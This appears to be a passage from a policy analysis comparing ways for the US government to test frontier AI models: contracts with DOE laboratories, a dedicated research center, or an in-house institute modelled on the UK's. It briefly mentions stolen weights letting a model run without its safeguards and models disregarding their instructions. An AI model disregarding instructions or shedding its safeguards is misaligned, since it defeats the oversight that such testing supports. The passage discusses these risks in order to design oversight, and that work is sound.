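### Access to the models

CAISI's testers see only what the companies agree to show them. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would fix this more fully than any of the other plans, because DOE could demand the weights and training data as well as the finished product.

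Whoever holds a model's weights also has to protect them, because a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards, and the owner could not get the copy back. The CAISI+ memo therefore calls for a facility cut off from outside networks and able to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. It proposes using DOE's classified computers at the start, but in the long term using DOE's machines mainly for less sensitive tests. The laboratories' secure sites are an advantage, but the memo's author apparently did not think them secure enough to house the most advanced models permanently.

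Testers can also go to the model. Amodei would require companies to admit evaluators with "roughly employee-like access", and the November framework would station federal examiners there, as the government does at large banks and nuclear plants. The weights then stay at the company, which leaves one fewer copy to steal. But an examiner cannot type secret facts about bomb design into a company's ordinary computer, so tests on nuclear weapons questions have to run at a classified site. Most research into why a model disregards its instructions has no such restriction and could take place at the company.

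### Ties to the companies

DOE's laboratories partner with the AI companies, and Congress has funded the department to build models with industry. If one of those models passed the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, DOE would be testing its own product. The NRC sponsored its Texas center to avoid a similar conflict over Yucca Mountain.

Liu argued that FFRDCs can be independent because their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. This holds if the sponsor enforces those limits, but most DOE laboratories are also FFRDCs and still work closely with AI companies. The sponsor would have to forbid relationships that threaten the laboratory's independence, or at least make the laboratory disclose them before each order, as section 170A does for nuclear work. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no such rule.

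Private testers have their own ties to industry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that CAISI and Scale AI developed to measure how much models help a novice with work that could be harmless or dangerous. Scale builds testing systems for companies as well as governments, and Meta, which makes its own models, bought 49 percent of it in June 2025. The NRC had the same problem in 1998 when it looked for substitutes for the laboratories.

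### People and computers

Pay is a problem for any public body that wants to hire AI researchers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, people who go straight from a doctorate to an AI company often earn twice the pay limit for most federal employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times as much. Contractor-run laboratories are not bound by that limit, but they cannot offer shares in a fast-growing company.

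Some researchers would accept lower pay to work at a public laboratory. Many leading people in industry have looked for university posts at far lower salaries because they want to choose their subjects and publish. A public laboratory could attract them by offering the same freedom, provided its work was not mostly secret.

Computing power is less of an obstacle. The CAISI+ memo cites an estimate that a secure testing center would need 128 to 512 advanced chips. Even the larger figure is about 3 percent of the 16,000 chips Meta used to train one of its Llama models. The laboratories' supercomputers are far bigger than such a center would need, and would be more useful to researchers who want to train many small models from scratch and observe how unwanted behavior develops.

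The same memo put the technical staff needed at 80 to 150. Finding them would probably be harder than finding the chips.

### Results in time

A finding that arrives after a company has released its model can still help with the next one, but it cannot affect the decision to release. NRC agreements run much longer than the intervals at which AI companies replace their models:

| Activity or period | Length |
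|---|---|
| Most NRC laboratory agreements active in 2009 | One to five years |
| DualChem, from the announcement of the partnership to publication | 20 months |
| Setting up a recent FFRDC | About 18 months |
| The NRC's nuclear data study at Oak Ridge | 12.5 months |
| Gaps between Claude 3, 3.5, 3.7 and 4 (March 2024 to May 2025) | 3 to 8 months |
| Government access to a covered model before other trusted partners | Up to 30 days |
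| Anthropic's own wait before a new model may help improve later ones | 14 days |

Oak Ridge's draft project plan for the nuclear data study was due four weeks after the first meeting. On that schedule, a laboratory working under the June 2026 order would deliver its plan just as the government's early access ran out. The National Nuclear Security Administration had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet for about two months when Anthropic released the next version.

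Most of the time spent testing an AI model goes into building the test, so a team that already has one can test a new model quickly. Scale ran about 30 models through DualChem for its first publication. NRC staff can likewise check a new application with the TRACE code because the laboratories spent decades developing it and its predecessors. A five-year agreement could therefore suit AI if it paid a permanent team to build tests in advance, with a small separate order for each new model.

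The team would have to keep building new tests, because an AI test may lose much of its value within a few years, whereas a reactor experiment from the 1970s can still be useful for checking a computer code. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models learn tests that are in wide circulation, which makes high scores meaningless. DualChem's developers have kept its questions private.

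The NRC's applicants also have to wait, because nobody may start a commercial reactor while its licence is undecided. A slow laboratory therefore delays the applicant, but the regulator can still decide whether the reactor may start. AI companies have no similar obligation to wait. A power to hold back releases would do more than faster contracts to make laboratory results timely, but it would also delay useful products and give testers less reason to hurry. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment, which suggests that a company can tolerate a two-month delay, at least when it chooses the delay itself.

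### For and against the laboratories

The best argument for using the laboratories is that they have knowledge the government will not let anyone else have. A private auditor cannot hire a team of nuclear weapons designers and give them a place to discuss their work. According to CSIS, Lawrence Livermore also has a directorate that tracks the spread of weapons, so its staff know what real weapons programs have tried and where they failed.

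The laboratories can also keep research teams going for decades, as Oak Ridge did with its work on reactor steel. A group that had tested every major model for ten years could notice slow changes that a newly hired auditor would miss. It would also be less exposed to politics than CAISI, because laboratory researchers work for a contractor rather than the administration.

Critics can answer that DOE's enthusiasm for AI is a standing conflict of interest, and that secrecy would hide its effects. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill requires classified testing. The developer would get a report and Congress would get a summary and recommendations, but the bill does not require DOE to publish anything. It calls for independent assessments only "to the extent feasible". Outsiders could not correct unpublished tests the way they corrected the NRC's published risk studies. Heavy secrecy would also make a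 laboratory less attractive to researchers who would give up a higher salary to publish.

The Congressional Research Service lists ordinary problems that can also arise between an agency and its contracted centers: weak oversight, contracts awarded without competition and gradual expansion into work outside the center's purpose. After concerns about how it managed the laboratories, DOE tightened control, which then drew complaints of micromanagement.

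The balance of these arguments depends on the danger. For nuclear weapons, hardly anyone outside the laboratories could do the work, and much of the secrecy is unavoidable. Chemistry is less clear-cut. DualChem's questions came from experts whom Scale recruited, and its results were informative, showing that the models usually answered even questions they had identified as open to harmful use. For unintended behaviour, weapons expertise is no help and little of the research needs to be classified, so DOE's ties to the companies weigh more heavily. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill explicitly covers this behaviour and would still assign it to the department.

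### Three designs compared

The British government employs its AI testers directly. It set up the forerunner of the UK AI Security Institute in 2023 with £100 million. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000 a year by adding an allowance to normal civil service pay. Like CAISI, it depends on companies' consent and cannot block a release.

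The institute and its US counterpart tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and published their results four weeks after it. The institute also gives away its testing software, Inspect, so outsiders can examine and reuse its methods. In February 2025 ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and told it to focus more on national security and crime. They could do this without renegotiating a contract, which is convenient for a government but a risk for long-term research.

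The table compares the British model with the two American options.

| Condition | Contracts with DOE laboratories | Dedicated FFRDC | In-house institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse a release | Needs a new law | Needs a new law | Needs a new law |
| Claim on the researchers' time | Needs DOE's consent or a new law | Sponsor's contract | Direct, as employer |
| Access to models | Voluntary at present | Voluntary at present | Voluntary at present |
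| Independence from AI companies | Weak, because of partnerships | Strong if the sponsor bans outside ties | Fairly strong, though it recruits from the companies |
| Pay | Above federal limits, below industry | Above federal limits, below industry | Government scales, with allowances |
| Computing power | Very large, shared with other science | Has to buy or borrow it | Has to buy or borrow it |
| Nuclear weapons knowledge | Unmatched | Has to borrow it | Has to borrow it |
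| Time to start | Teams exist; a new order takes months | About 18 months | About a year to first published tests in Britain |
| Yearly cost | Depends on the orders | Tens of millions of dollars to about $130 million | $67 million to $155 million for CAISI+ |

The choice of institution does not provide a power to refuse releases or a right to see the weights. A government that set up an excellent laboratory without either would get better advice, but companies could ignore it. A regulator with both powers could work with any of the three designs, although it would need to guard against different weaknesses in each.

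A dedicated center would be the most independent choice for research on unintended behaviour, because its sponsor could ban consulting for AI companies from the first day and its staff could publish. But the Commerce Department would have to wait for it. The department's existing cybersecurity center took 17 months from the first public notice to the signed contract, long enough for an AI company to release several models. A dedicated center would also depend on one sponsor's budget, as the Texas waste center did.

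An in-house institute can change course fastest, because the people who run the tests work beside those who advise ministers. It is also the most exposed if ministers dislike a result. CAISI has had this problem on a much smaller budget. A larger budget alone would not solve it, and a fixed duty to publish would help more.

The designs can also be combined. The Federation of American Scientists proposed that an expanded CAISI oversee the new center, and the CAISI+ memo proposed pairing a government institute with DOE's computers. In such a system, the institute's own staff could decide what to test and check the answers, the center could study why models misbehave, and the weapons laboratories could handle the classified questions. The NRC has a similar arrangement: it employs its own analysts, funds a dedicated center in Texas and orders work from DOE's laboratories.
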